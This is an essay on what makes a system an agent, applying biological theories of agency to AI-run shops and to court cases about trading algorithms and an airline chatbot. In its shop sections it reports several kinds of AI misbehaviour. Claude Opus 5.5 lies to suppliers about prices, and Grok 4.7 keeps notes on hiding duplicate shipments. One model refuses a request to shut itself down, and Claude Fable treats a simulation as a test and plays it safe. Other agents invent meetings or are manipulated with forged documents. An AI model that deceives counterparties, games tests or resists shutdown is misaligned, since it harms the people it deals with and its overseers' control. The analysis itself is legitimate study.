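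The first condition is individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. They define such a system as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. A bacterium meets this condition because its chemical reactions produce the membrane that holds them together. A typical program doesn't, because people and machines outside it keep it running. A starved cell also falls apart, while a program's file stays unchanged when the program stops.

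Barandiaran and colleagues add that an agent's boundary cannot depend on an observer. The observer is also an agent, so its boundary would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some agents must have boundaries that don't depend on an observer, but not that all must. Once there are people, they can draw a boundary around a robot and ask whether what is inside it acts.

The second condition is that the system is the source of the interaction. This cannot simply mean that it supplies the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can one always tell from the movement, because a diver and a person who slips off the same cliff fall in nearly the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the difference with three equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

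- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), during some interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. In the third, the system itself changes some of these conditions at certain times, as the diver does by jumping. A bacterium does it by changing how often it tumbles. But a program that opens a valve also changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings interact, so this requirement excludes little software. The three authors admit that the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what is just another variable.

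Finally, the system must act by norms of its own. Whatever anyone thinks, sugar is good for the bacterium because it helps to keep its network of reactions going, and poison is bad for it because it destroys that network. A program trained to maximise a score has a norm too, but somebody else chose it. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat systems that only optimise an externally fixed function as models of agency. That would exclude DQN, the Atari-playing program that Butlin considers an agent.

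Their examples show how the conditions work together:

| System | Marks itself off? | Source of the interaction? | Norms of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
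| Bacterium whose steering depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can barely use, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. This steering does not depend on what the chemical does for the cell. The bacterium resembles the simulated rat that kept pressing the lever after the pellets had made it ill. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a subsystem which follows a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, works like an external constraint, though they leave open how to treat reflexes. By that strict standard, the best-known kind of bacterial steering may not be an action. Dretske would exclude it too, because the steering is inherited rather than learned.

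### Jaeger on self-manufacture

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger draws a stronger conclusion from similar premises. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he argues that algorithms are not agents and will not become agents on anything like today's computers. His main argument has four steps.

1. A living cell manufactures itself. Its metabolism makes proteins and fats, the proteins fold into working shape only in the cell's regulated interior, and a membrane made of these same materials keeps the interior regulated.
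2. Such a system exists only as long as it keeps working, so staying alive is a goal that nobody gave it.
3. An algorithm gets its instructions, its data and its objective from people, and can lie in storage indefinitely without doing anything to preserve itself.
4. So an algorithm's goals always come from outside, and whatever it does, it does on somebody's behalf.

This explains why a bacterium differs from the wind and the rain. A hurricane or a candle flame also keeps itself going by using up energy, but it does not build the structures that channel the energy. Jaeger stresses that none of this requires thought or intention, so his phrase that organisms "set their own intrinsic goals" is a little misleading. A bacterium has a goal that nobody gave it, staying alive, but it did not choose that goal and cannot choose another. Philosophers who reserve full agency for beings that act for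 reasons can accept everything he writes about bacteria.

Jaeger's second argument is that algorithms and organisms operate in different kinds of world. An algorithm exists in a "small world" that consists of its code, its formatted data and the computer's architecture, where every problem is well defined. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and they first have to work out what is relevant. Even a bacterium does this when it distinguishes food from poison.

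The comparison is not quite fair to algorithms. A robot's program receives only the signals its sensors deliver, but a bacterium is also limited to what its few types of receptor detect. Evolution fixed those receptors in advance, much as engineers choose a robot's camera. Jaeger can correctly reply that the cell makes its own receptors, whereas somebody has to attach the camera, but this returns to the argument about self-manufacture and does not show that the cell's world is larger. His claim that algorithms cannot handle common sense or ambiguity is also much less convincing now that language models deal with vague requests every day.

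Jaeger concedes that programs can simulate self-production, as John von Neumann showed with patterns on a grid that copy themselves. But he doubts that a simulation would be an agent. In a cell, the genes specify the enzymes that read them, so the "software" builds its own "hardware", whereas a simulated cell doesn't change the hardware it runs on. If anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, he expects it to come from a biology laboratory.

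### A library that talks

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024, since revised) applies the three conditions to language models and concludes that the models clearly fail two and partly fail the third.

On individuality, they find it hard even to say what the system is. It could be the text in process, the network that transforms it, or the hardware, which works in the same way whatever it computes. None of these produces or sustains itself. On norms, they point out that people chose the error function used to train the model, and that nothing is at stake for the model when it fails. They add that a model can often identify its mistakes when asked, but does not notice them unprompted. This last point is weak evidence now that models trained to reason step by step often correct themselves along the way, but the argument about who chose the error function does not depend on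 it.

Barandiaran and Almendros give a more qualified verdict on the remaining condition, that an agent be a source of what happens. A bare language model only responds, and they compare it to something that rolls downhill from wherever the prompt has put it. But its output also becomes part of its input, so it partly reshapes the slope as it goes. Engineers strengthen this effect when they add external memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools or access to other models. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that such additions make the model more of a source of what happens, but they still don't consider it an agent, because it gains neither a self to maintain nor norms of its own.

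They call language models "interlocutor automata" but don't consider them trivial. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which lets people converse with the vast body of writing it was trained on. They distinguish an action, which an agent defines for itself, from an operation, which somebody else defines. A person and a machine can both complete the same translation, but the person acts while the machine only operates. The training texts give the model's output the structure of purposeful behaviour, without a purpose behind it. Any goals the machine has are therefore borrowed, which is much like Searle's claim about meaning.

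This status is a fairly good description of a chatbot that answers one question. It is less informative about a model that works for hours towards a result, reads error messages and changes its plan. Barandiaran and Almendros can still call each step an operation, but they would then be saying only that the goal came from outside the model.

### Where goals come from and who has them

A defender of software can accept that self-maintenance explains how goals first appeared but deny that everything with goals must maintain itself. People adopt goals from parents, teachers and employers, and those goals become their own. Jaeger would answer that a person who adopts a goal already has a life in which it can matter, and that a program has no such life, so a goal it is given does not become its own.

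That answer works best for goals that serve survival, and many human goals don't. A hunger striker pursues a political aim by refusing the food the body needs. Jaeger treats suicide as a curious exception and explains most self-sacrifice by organisms by its benefit to their relatives. Barandiaran and Almendros have a better explanation. They hold that people also maintain a network of habits and commitments, so a philosopher struggles over a sentence to remain the philosopher he takes himself to be. The hunger striker similarly preserves an identity, even though fasting harms the body.

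This extension makes the theory more plausible for people, but it also makes machines harder to exclude. If a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour is enough for agency, then metabolism isn't required. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they encourage roboticists to look for this kind of organisation. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) starts instead from hierarchical control and its relation to goal-directedness, and engineers might try to build such control too.

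Suppose an engineer writes two programs that restart each other after a crash and move to another computer when theirs runs short of memory. Without the other, each would eventually stop for good, so they depend on each other. Taken literally, the definition seems to include this pair, because it is a network of mutually dependent processes that changes its relation to the environment in a way that keeps it going.

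The programs depend on computers they did not build, just as a bacterium depends on sugar it did not make. Their rule for moving came from the engineer, as the bacterium's rule for tumbling came from evolution. The best objection is that the pair maintains very little of itself, whereas a bacterium makes nearly all its parts. This difference is large, but it is one of degree, and engineers could reduce it. The pair has gained a stake in its own continuation, though only in a thin sense. It understands nothing and is far less capable than a language model with no such stake. Self-maintenance can occur without intelligent action, and vice versa.

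### Agency relative to a frame

Any definition of agency may face this uncertainty about what to count as part of a system, or as a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a frame of reference, and that the choice is arbitrary. They adopt the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, but treat adapting to one's goals as a fourth condition, separate from having them, and argue that each condition depends on such a choice.

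**Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, one can draw a learning program's boundary around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers, and the best policy for the "agent" may depend on that choice.

Defenders of the biological view can reply to Bohr that the stick isn't part of the network that maintains itself, because it does not run down when the person lets go of it. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify tools and surroundings that come to depend on the agent, but their criterion settles many cases without relying on an observer's preference.

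For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, whose method for finding agents gives different answers depending on which variables the experimenter includes. The thermostat was an agent only together with its designers. The biological view is most open to objection on this point, given what its own proponents admit about the modeller's choice.

Any behaviour is consistent with some goal, as Dennett's lectern illustrates, and this can be proved in general. If a system receives zero reward whatever it does, every way of behaving earns the same total and is therefore optimal. So an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to single out a meaningful goal.

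This argument is about what one can infer from inputs and outputs, and it is a serious problem for anyone who judges agents "solely" by how they act. It has less force against Jaeger or Barandiaran, who derive the bacterium's norm from what the cell needs to survive. They still have to choose whose survival counts when a cell dies and its relatives benefit, but they can know that poison is bad for the cell without choosing a reward function.

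**Adaptivity.** Whether a program that always gives the same output for the same input can adapt depends on whether a change in output is enough or its rule must change. The same question applies to the bacterium, which tumbles less when sugar increases but never alters its rule. Barandiaran and colleagues count a change as adaptive if it helps to maintain the system. A critic can call this another choice of frame, but Barandiaran and colleagues give a reason for choosing it.

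Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Their conclusion that *every* measurement of agency depends on a frame is stronger than their premises. They claim only that two reasonable choices lead to different verdicts on the source of action in some cases, and on adaptivity for many systems. A swimming bacterium might still have more agency than a gas in a container under every reasonable frame.

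A verdict can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track, and both figures are correct. But physicists have exact rules for converting one figure into the other, and nobody has such rules for agency. Without them, two people who disagree about whether a program is an agent can state their frames and still have no way to settle which one to use. Dennett would choose the frame that predicts best, and Jaeger would choose the one that follows the boundaries organisms make for themselves. Baker would probably reject choosing a frame at all, since a person who intends to do something does not need an observer's frame to know who intends it.

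## The language model that runs a shop

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs change something and the results come back to it. Where such a system ends and which goals are its own are practical questions. In one of the best-documented examples, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in spring 2025. It sold snacks to staff in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The two companies later gave newer models more tools, and Andon Labs went on to larger businesses, so it is possible to score both an early and a recent system on Poole's criteria.

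### The first shop

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. As Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the nickname Claudius. Its written instructions told it that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It had tools to:

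- search the web for products and suppliers;
- email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee;
- email wholesalers;
- talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service;
- change the prices at the checkout;
- keep notes.

The model needed the notes because it could take in only a limited amount of text at a time (its context window), and the shop's history would soon have exceeded that limit. The email tool could not reach the outside world. Andon Labs played the wholesaler, without making this clear to the model.

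Claudius lost money. An employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and colleagues began ordering metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost. It then bought many of them for more than it was charging, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

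On 31 March Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes a meeting that never took place, at which security explained that somebody had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius told the staff this story and went back to selling snacks. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

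### New models, tools and colleagues

Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed several things at once. They replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They gave Claudius a database of customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and a stock list that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius could now collect payment before ordering, though it still had to check with a person before buying anything.

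According to Anthropic's December follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), the business recovered: weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and Claudius had opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Andon Labs also tried other models, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, six language models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, before costs.

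Two more agents joined Claudius. Clothius designed and sold T-shirts and other branded goods, many at a decent profit. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, had to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour turned down over a hundred requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many. In one message it gave revenue as $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too little. Some nights Claudius and Seymour chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite its chief executive.

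Anthropic thought it helped most to force Claudius to follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. But Claudius remained gullible, and during a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee persuaded it that a colleague called Mihir had been elected chief executive. Claudius and Seymour were also ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

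Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and that it went bankrupt. Among other tricks, they used a forged document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's powers, and Seymour accepted it.

### A store, a café and a simulated year

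*A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a company credit card, internet access and $100,000 to design, open and staff a shop in San Francisco. Luna advertised the jobs and chose the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. According to NBC News, people at Andon Labs set up the technical systems, opened Luna's bank and email accounts and still approved large purchases. By September the shop had few customers and was losing money fast, according to an account relayed by Slashdot. Schäfer also reports losses in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, but describes the employees as satisfied.

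Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, got better press coverage. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) called it a success, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reported that the café also passed a Swedish labour inspection. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that, a year after the first office machine, he doubted humans could do much better at running one. He has an interest in saying so, but he readily admitted that the café and the store were harder to run.

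Simulations allow a fairer comparison between models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the site. It has to find suppliers, haggle by email, move stock and set prices. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The table gives average final balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

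| Model | Average balance after a year | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much as the best model. Andon Labs calculated this figure rather than measuring it in human trials.

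Models have done much worse with businesses they invent themselves and run in the real world. In Andon Labs' new test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, 15 such businesses had together made 12 sales and lost $2,742 by early December 2026. They included a maker of funeral programmes and a translation service. Many human start-ups also lose money in their first weeks, so it is too soon to conclude much from these results.

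### Scores on Poole's criteria

These scores are a judgement, and the reasons for them follow. The right-hand column covers the systems of 2026, real and simulated.

| Criterion | Claudius in spring 2025 | Systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions suit goals and circumstances | Poor | Good in simulation, uneven in real shops |
| Flexibility | Fair | Good |
| Learning from experience | Poor | Fair |
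| Sensible choices under limits | Poor | Good on one task, weaker on many at once |

**Goals and circumstances.** Claudius was supposed to make a profit, but a human shopkeeper with its record would soon have been fired. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told people to pay into an account it had made up. It did some things well, such as quickly finding two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk.

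The best models of 2026 multiply their starting money about thirtyfold in the simulation, so they clearly pursue a profit. Models still make odd mistakes when they run real businesses. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Mona had presumably read a lot about eggs, but it had no direct experience of the kitchen. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

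A model can also misjudge what kind of situation it is in. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulated year as a test and remembered the research paper about it. The model suspected a trap when a supplier closed and a test question when a customer complained. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. Fable was right that it was in a test, and the test does include dishonest suppliers. But it was scored on its bank balance, and small orders were a bad way to increase that, whether or not the shop was real. Also in 2026, Anthropic found the opposite error in a different setting, judging that some of its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real while they pursued a task.

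How well the models do on this criterion also depends on which edition of the textbook one uses. Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 for a soda and told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the false price. On another occasion it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Under the instructions only the balance counts, so these lies suited the goal. They were arguably intelligent by the 1998 criteria, but would rate lower by those of the 2023 edition, which include effects on society among the consequences an agent should consider.

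**Flexibility.** Even the first Claudius adapted to its customers. It built up a line of what it called "specialty metal items", and when an employee suggested taking advance orders, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. But it gave in to almost anyone who pushed, and so neglected the profit it was supposed to make. An agent that changes its plans whenever a customer complains is responsive to its environment, but not flexible in a way that serves its goal.

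The stronger recent models cope with delayed deliveries and suppliers that disappear, and Andon Labs reports that the best of them show no decline in activity over the simulated year. They also seem harder to manipulate. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried to trick a purchasing agent called Vendo. One used Claude to forge a letter from the hotel that named senior colleagues and approved a forbidden purchase. Vendo refused. A much cruder forgery might have worked on Claudius a year earlier. One remaining weakness is that agents like Luna have difficulty acting without a direct prompt, as Pandey (2026) notes in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

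A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it runs a shop. Anything it learns during that time has to be in its input text or its notes.

Neither was reliable for Claudius. An employee asked why it offered a discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius praised the point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The notes could also preserve mistakes, such as the record of the meeting with security that never took place.

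Notes were still a weak point in 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna dealt with an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but did not retain it, so people had to remind it of its own rules. However, Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was no longer among the strongest models by then. In the simulation, Grok 4.7 did carry a policy forward through its notes, though a bad one. It wrote that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers, and treated this as standing policy.

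Training new versions of the model is another way to improve. Anthropic suggested using reinforcement learning to reward a model for sound business decisions, but in the second phase it still used general models that had become better at many things, rather than one trained specially as a shopkeeper. If a company replaces a forgetful clerk with a more careful one, the company does better, but neither clerk has learnt anything. Retraining can also give a model knowledge that worsens its results. Fable knew from its training how the simulated test worked, and it would probably have earned more without that knowledge.

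**Choices under limits.** Claudius could not see the shop or keep its whole history in context. These limits excuse some of its errors, but not the price of the cubes, because it had a search tool and did not use it. Its prices improved once the experimenters made it check before quoting. The size of the context window does not seem to have been the main problem either. Steel.dev's summary of the first version of the simulated test reports no clear link between breakdowns and a full context window. In that test, models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and then rarely recovered.

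Recovery matters because the runs are so long. Suppose that a model makes a ruinous mistake in one message out of 1,000 and never corrects one. Its chance of getting through 3,000 messages without ruin is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If the model makes such a mistake only once in 10,000 messages, the business has a 0.74 chance of surviving the year. So a small improvement in each step, or in noticing errors, can decide whether it survives. This may partly explain why Grok went from $35 to over $10,000 in a few versions.

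Doing many things at once is still difficult. When dozens of requests arrived together, Vendo lost track of several and recorded purchases it had not made. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. On a single task, some models now do well with modest resources. A simulated year costs $104 in computing fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, yet Sol earns 93 per cent as much. Fees are only a rough measure of computation, but an agent that does nearly as well with an eighth of the budget is surely choosing sensibly.

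### Which thing is the agent?

The name "Claudius" could refer to at least four things, although all these scores are given as if it referred to one. The first is the model, a file of weights that Anthropic also uses for many other conversations. The second is an instance, which is one run of that model, and Anthropic calls Claudius "an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7". The third is the loop, which consists of the running model together with its instructions, tools and notes. The fourth is the character, a shopkeeper with a name and an email address.

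The answer affects at least two of the scores.

| If the agent is | Did it learn between spring and December 2025? | Did giving away a tungsten cube suit its goals? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | No, newer models replaced it | Perhaps, if training had made it eager to please |
| One instance | No, it ended when the model changed | No, its instructions were to make a profit |
| The loop | It improved, largely because engineers rebuilt it | No, for the same reason |
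| The character | Yes, Claudius became a better shopkeeper | No, a shop owner wants to make money |

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which led it to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. This makes the free cube in the first row of the table less strange, because giving one away is quite appropriate for a helpful friend. Claudius was a bad agent judged by the goal in its instructions, but it may have been a rather good one judged by the disposition it acquired in training. Somebody has to decide which of these is the agent's goal before applying Poole's first criterion.

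The number of agents also depends on what counts as the agent. Claudius and Seymour Cash ran on the same model, so if the model is the agent, the company had only one, which was sending messages to itself. On the other views there were two. In Anthropic's experience, the supervisor shared many of the blind spots of the agent it was supervising, which is some evidence that there was only one. But the two had different instructions and information, and one could turn down the other's requests, which suggests that they were separate agents.

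The simulated test is a good argument against identifying the agent with the character. Every model that takes it receives the same instructions, which begin with the statement that it is Charles Paxton, an autonomous AI agent. If Charles Paxton were the agent, the same agent would have earned both $15,515 and $35. The role does make a difference, as the persona did in Jones and Bergen's imitation game, but it does so through the instructions, which are part of the loop.

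The weights alone are not a good candidate either. Like a written-down algorithm, they do nothing until a computer runs them. An instance without tools can write that a drink costs $2.95, but it can't change the price at the checkout. The loop is the smallest of these candidates that perceives the shop, changes it and receives the results, so it fits Poole and Mackworth's definition best. It also explains why better tools can improve an agent. But the loop has no obvious identity over time. By December 2025 engineers had replaced the model, rewritten the instructions and added most of the tools, and little besides the name and the business connected the new Claudius with the old one.

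It is also unclear where the loop ends. Poole and Mackworth allow an agent to use any actuators it can control, and Claudius restocked its fridge by emailing people. But Claudius hardly controlled these people, since they were also running the experiment and could overrule it. When Claudius announced that Mihir was the chief executive, they put Seymour back in charge.

The dismissal of Luna's employee raises the same problem with more at stake. Pandey reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and recommended dismissal, and that humans then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Yet *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that Luna "owns" the outcomes and that if the store fails, "it's my failure". Luna also told Sherwood News that it makes the strategic decisions and is responsible for the store's success or failure. These statements show what role the model has been given,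 and are poor evidence of anything else. The post also says that no human approved Luna's orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards in advance. That may well be true, but people did approve the large purchases, and the money came from Andon Labs.

### The dispute over the word

Anthropic describes agents as "entities that can make decisions for themselves and act in the real world". Claudius clearly acted in the real world, since it sold people tungsten. Saying that it made decisions for itself could mean only that nobody had to approve each price, or it could mean that Claudius had a self that made the decisions. Companies that sell agents benefit from this ambiguity, and some researchers have tried to remove it.

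Brinnae Bent argued in 2025 that the term "agent" has been diluted beyond usefulness, and proposed minimum requirements for using it. These would clearly improve on a definition that counts rain as an agent, but applying them requires specifying what is being judged. For example, if an agent must have some ability to learn, Sonnet 3.7's fixed weights fail the requirement, while the loop with its notes may just pass.

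Timaite and Castelle avoid that difficulty by denying that agency belongs to an individual system. The dismissal in San Francisco fits their view well, because it involved a model, a policy the model had forgotten, people who reminded it, and other people who put the decision into effect. It seems artificial to pick out one of these as the agent that fired the employee. But human managers also depend on written policies, reminders from colleagues and a personnel department, and we still say that they act. An action that depends on several contributors can still have one or more agents among them, and some may contribute far more than others.

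Experiments could measure part of this. The simulated test changes the model but keeps the tools and instructions the same, so the large differences in the results are due to the model. The second phase of Project Vend changed all three together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. An experimenter could put Sonnet 3.7 into the newer set-up, or replace Luna with a simple checklist that recommends dismissal after a set number of late arrivals. If the checklist handled the dismissal case as well as Luna did, Luna's part in it would look rather small.

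In August 2026 Chai and Railton described agency as something that humans and AI systems have to different degrees. This fits the record of the shops better than a single line between agents and non-agents. The first Claudius could find suppliers and invent a service, but it could not keep to a decision about discounts for a week. A year later, Vendo resisted a forged letter but still lost track of its orders. No single number would describe either system well, and a system may improve in one respect while getting worse in another, as Fable did when it learned enough about tests to distrust its suppliers.

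Degrees of this kind may not add up to agency in the full sense. Baker would say that Claudius never intended to sell anything, however much it sold, and Jaeger would say that its goal came from its instructions and not from any need of its own. Vendo's refusal to shut down can be explained without such a need. A *Fortune* journalist had asked it to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, and when it refused, Petersson joked about an instinct for self-preservation. But Vendo had already refused an order for firearms from the same office, and a purchasing agent with no interest in its own survival would still have good reason not to let a customer switch it off before it had finished buying.

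## Programs that trade, advise and set prices, before the law

When a program like Vendo orders the wrong goods, a court has to decide who pays, even if philosophers leave open whether the program acted. People who say "the algorithm did it" may mean that the program caused the harm, that it also acted, or that it is also responsible. A tile that falls off a roof can cause an injury, but nobody thinks it acts. A dog that bites a postman causes an injury and, on most views, also acts, but its owner pays. An adult who hits the postman causes the injury, acts, and is responsible for it.

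### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine, a company in Singapore, ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98 per cent of the market-making there, which means it kept placing offers to buy and sell so that others could always trade. A program fetched prices from other exchanges and placed these offers. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and accidentally cut the program off from the outside prices. The program stopped placing new offers to trade ether for bitcoin, and the list of open orders slowly emptied.

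1. Quoine's platform calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best available price.
2. B2C2, an English trading company, had software that normally worked out its price from the 20 best orders on the list. It found too few, so it fell back on a price of 10 bitcoin per ether. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had entered this figure so that the software would always have something to calculate with.
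3. The platform matched the orders, and in 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin.

At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, B2C2 would have received about 12 bitcoin. The next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades, although completed orders were irreversible under its terms. B2C2 sued, and won at trial in 2019. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that Quoine had broken its contract.

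Quoine's main defence was that its customers had traded by mistake. One side's mistake does not normally undo a contract, because people need to rely on what others appear to have agreed to, but it can if the other side knew about the mistake. In an earlier Singapore case, a shop advertised a $3,854 printer for $66, and buyers who knew that this was an error could not insist on the price. Singapore courts may also help the mistaken party if the other side did not know about the mistake but should have, and also behaved improperly. Either way, Quoine had to show that somebody at B2C2 knew or should have known about the mistake.

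Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they took place. The judges still held that there were contracts, because one algorithm had made an offer and the other had accepted it. To decide what B2C2 knew, they looked at what its programmer knew. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and they reasoned that such a program does only what its programmer has set it to do. They also counted anything that the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned before the trades, because otherwise someone could discover a mistake and let the program exploit it.

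The majority therefore asked whether Boonen had entered the price knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and to take advantage of this. They concluded that he had not. He had lowered the figure twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10, and his main aims were to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also thought that the customers had been wrong about whether the platform would work properly, which is not a mistake about a term of the contract.

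The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and found it artificial to ask what Boonen had foreseen when he wrote the code. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades in the circumstances of that night, and he found the answer in Boonen's email. Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or any third party.

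Mance's solution seems fairer in this case. The majority's rule is rather lenient towards programmers who give little thought to how they might profit from other people's errors. The best argument for it is that both sides chose to let machines trade for them without a final check, and could have bargained for a right to cancel. Dhanoa, who compares the case with the stock market's flash crash of 2010 and a 2016 attack on a blockchain project called the DAO, thinks the courts reached the right result.

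None of the judges looked for the knowledge in the program itself, and doing so would not have helped Quoine. By McCarthy's generous standard, B2C2's software may have believed that there were too few orders on the list, but nothing in the software could count as a belief that somebody had made a mistake.

The judges' approach works less well for programs that learn. Engineers who train a program by reward write the training procedure but do not choose the program's later moves, so their state of mind explains little about any particular trade. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses the cases the decision left open, in which the same input can lead to different outputs and no human is involved.

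Determinism is a poor guide to which cases are hard, though, because the difficulty depends on how much of the program's behaviour its programmer's choices explain. A program that tosses a coin between two prices its programmer picked is not deterministic, but the prices are clearly the programmer's. DQN, which plays Atari games, can be completely deterministic once training stops, even though nobody decided what it should do on each screen.

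### The airline's chatbot

Knowledge was less of a problem in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,640.36 in total and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

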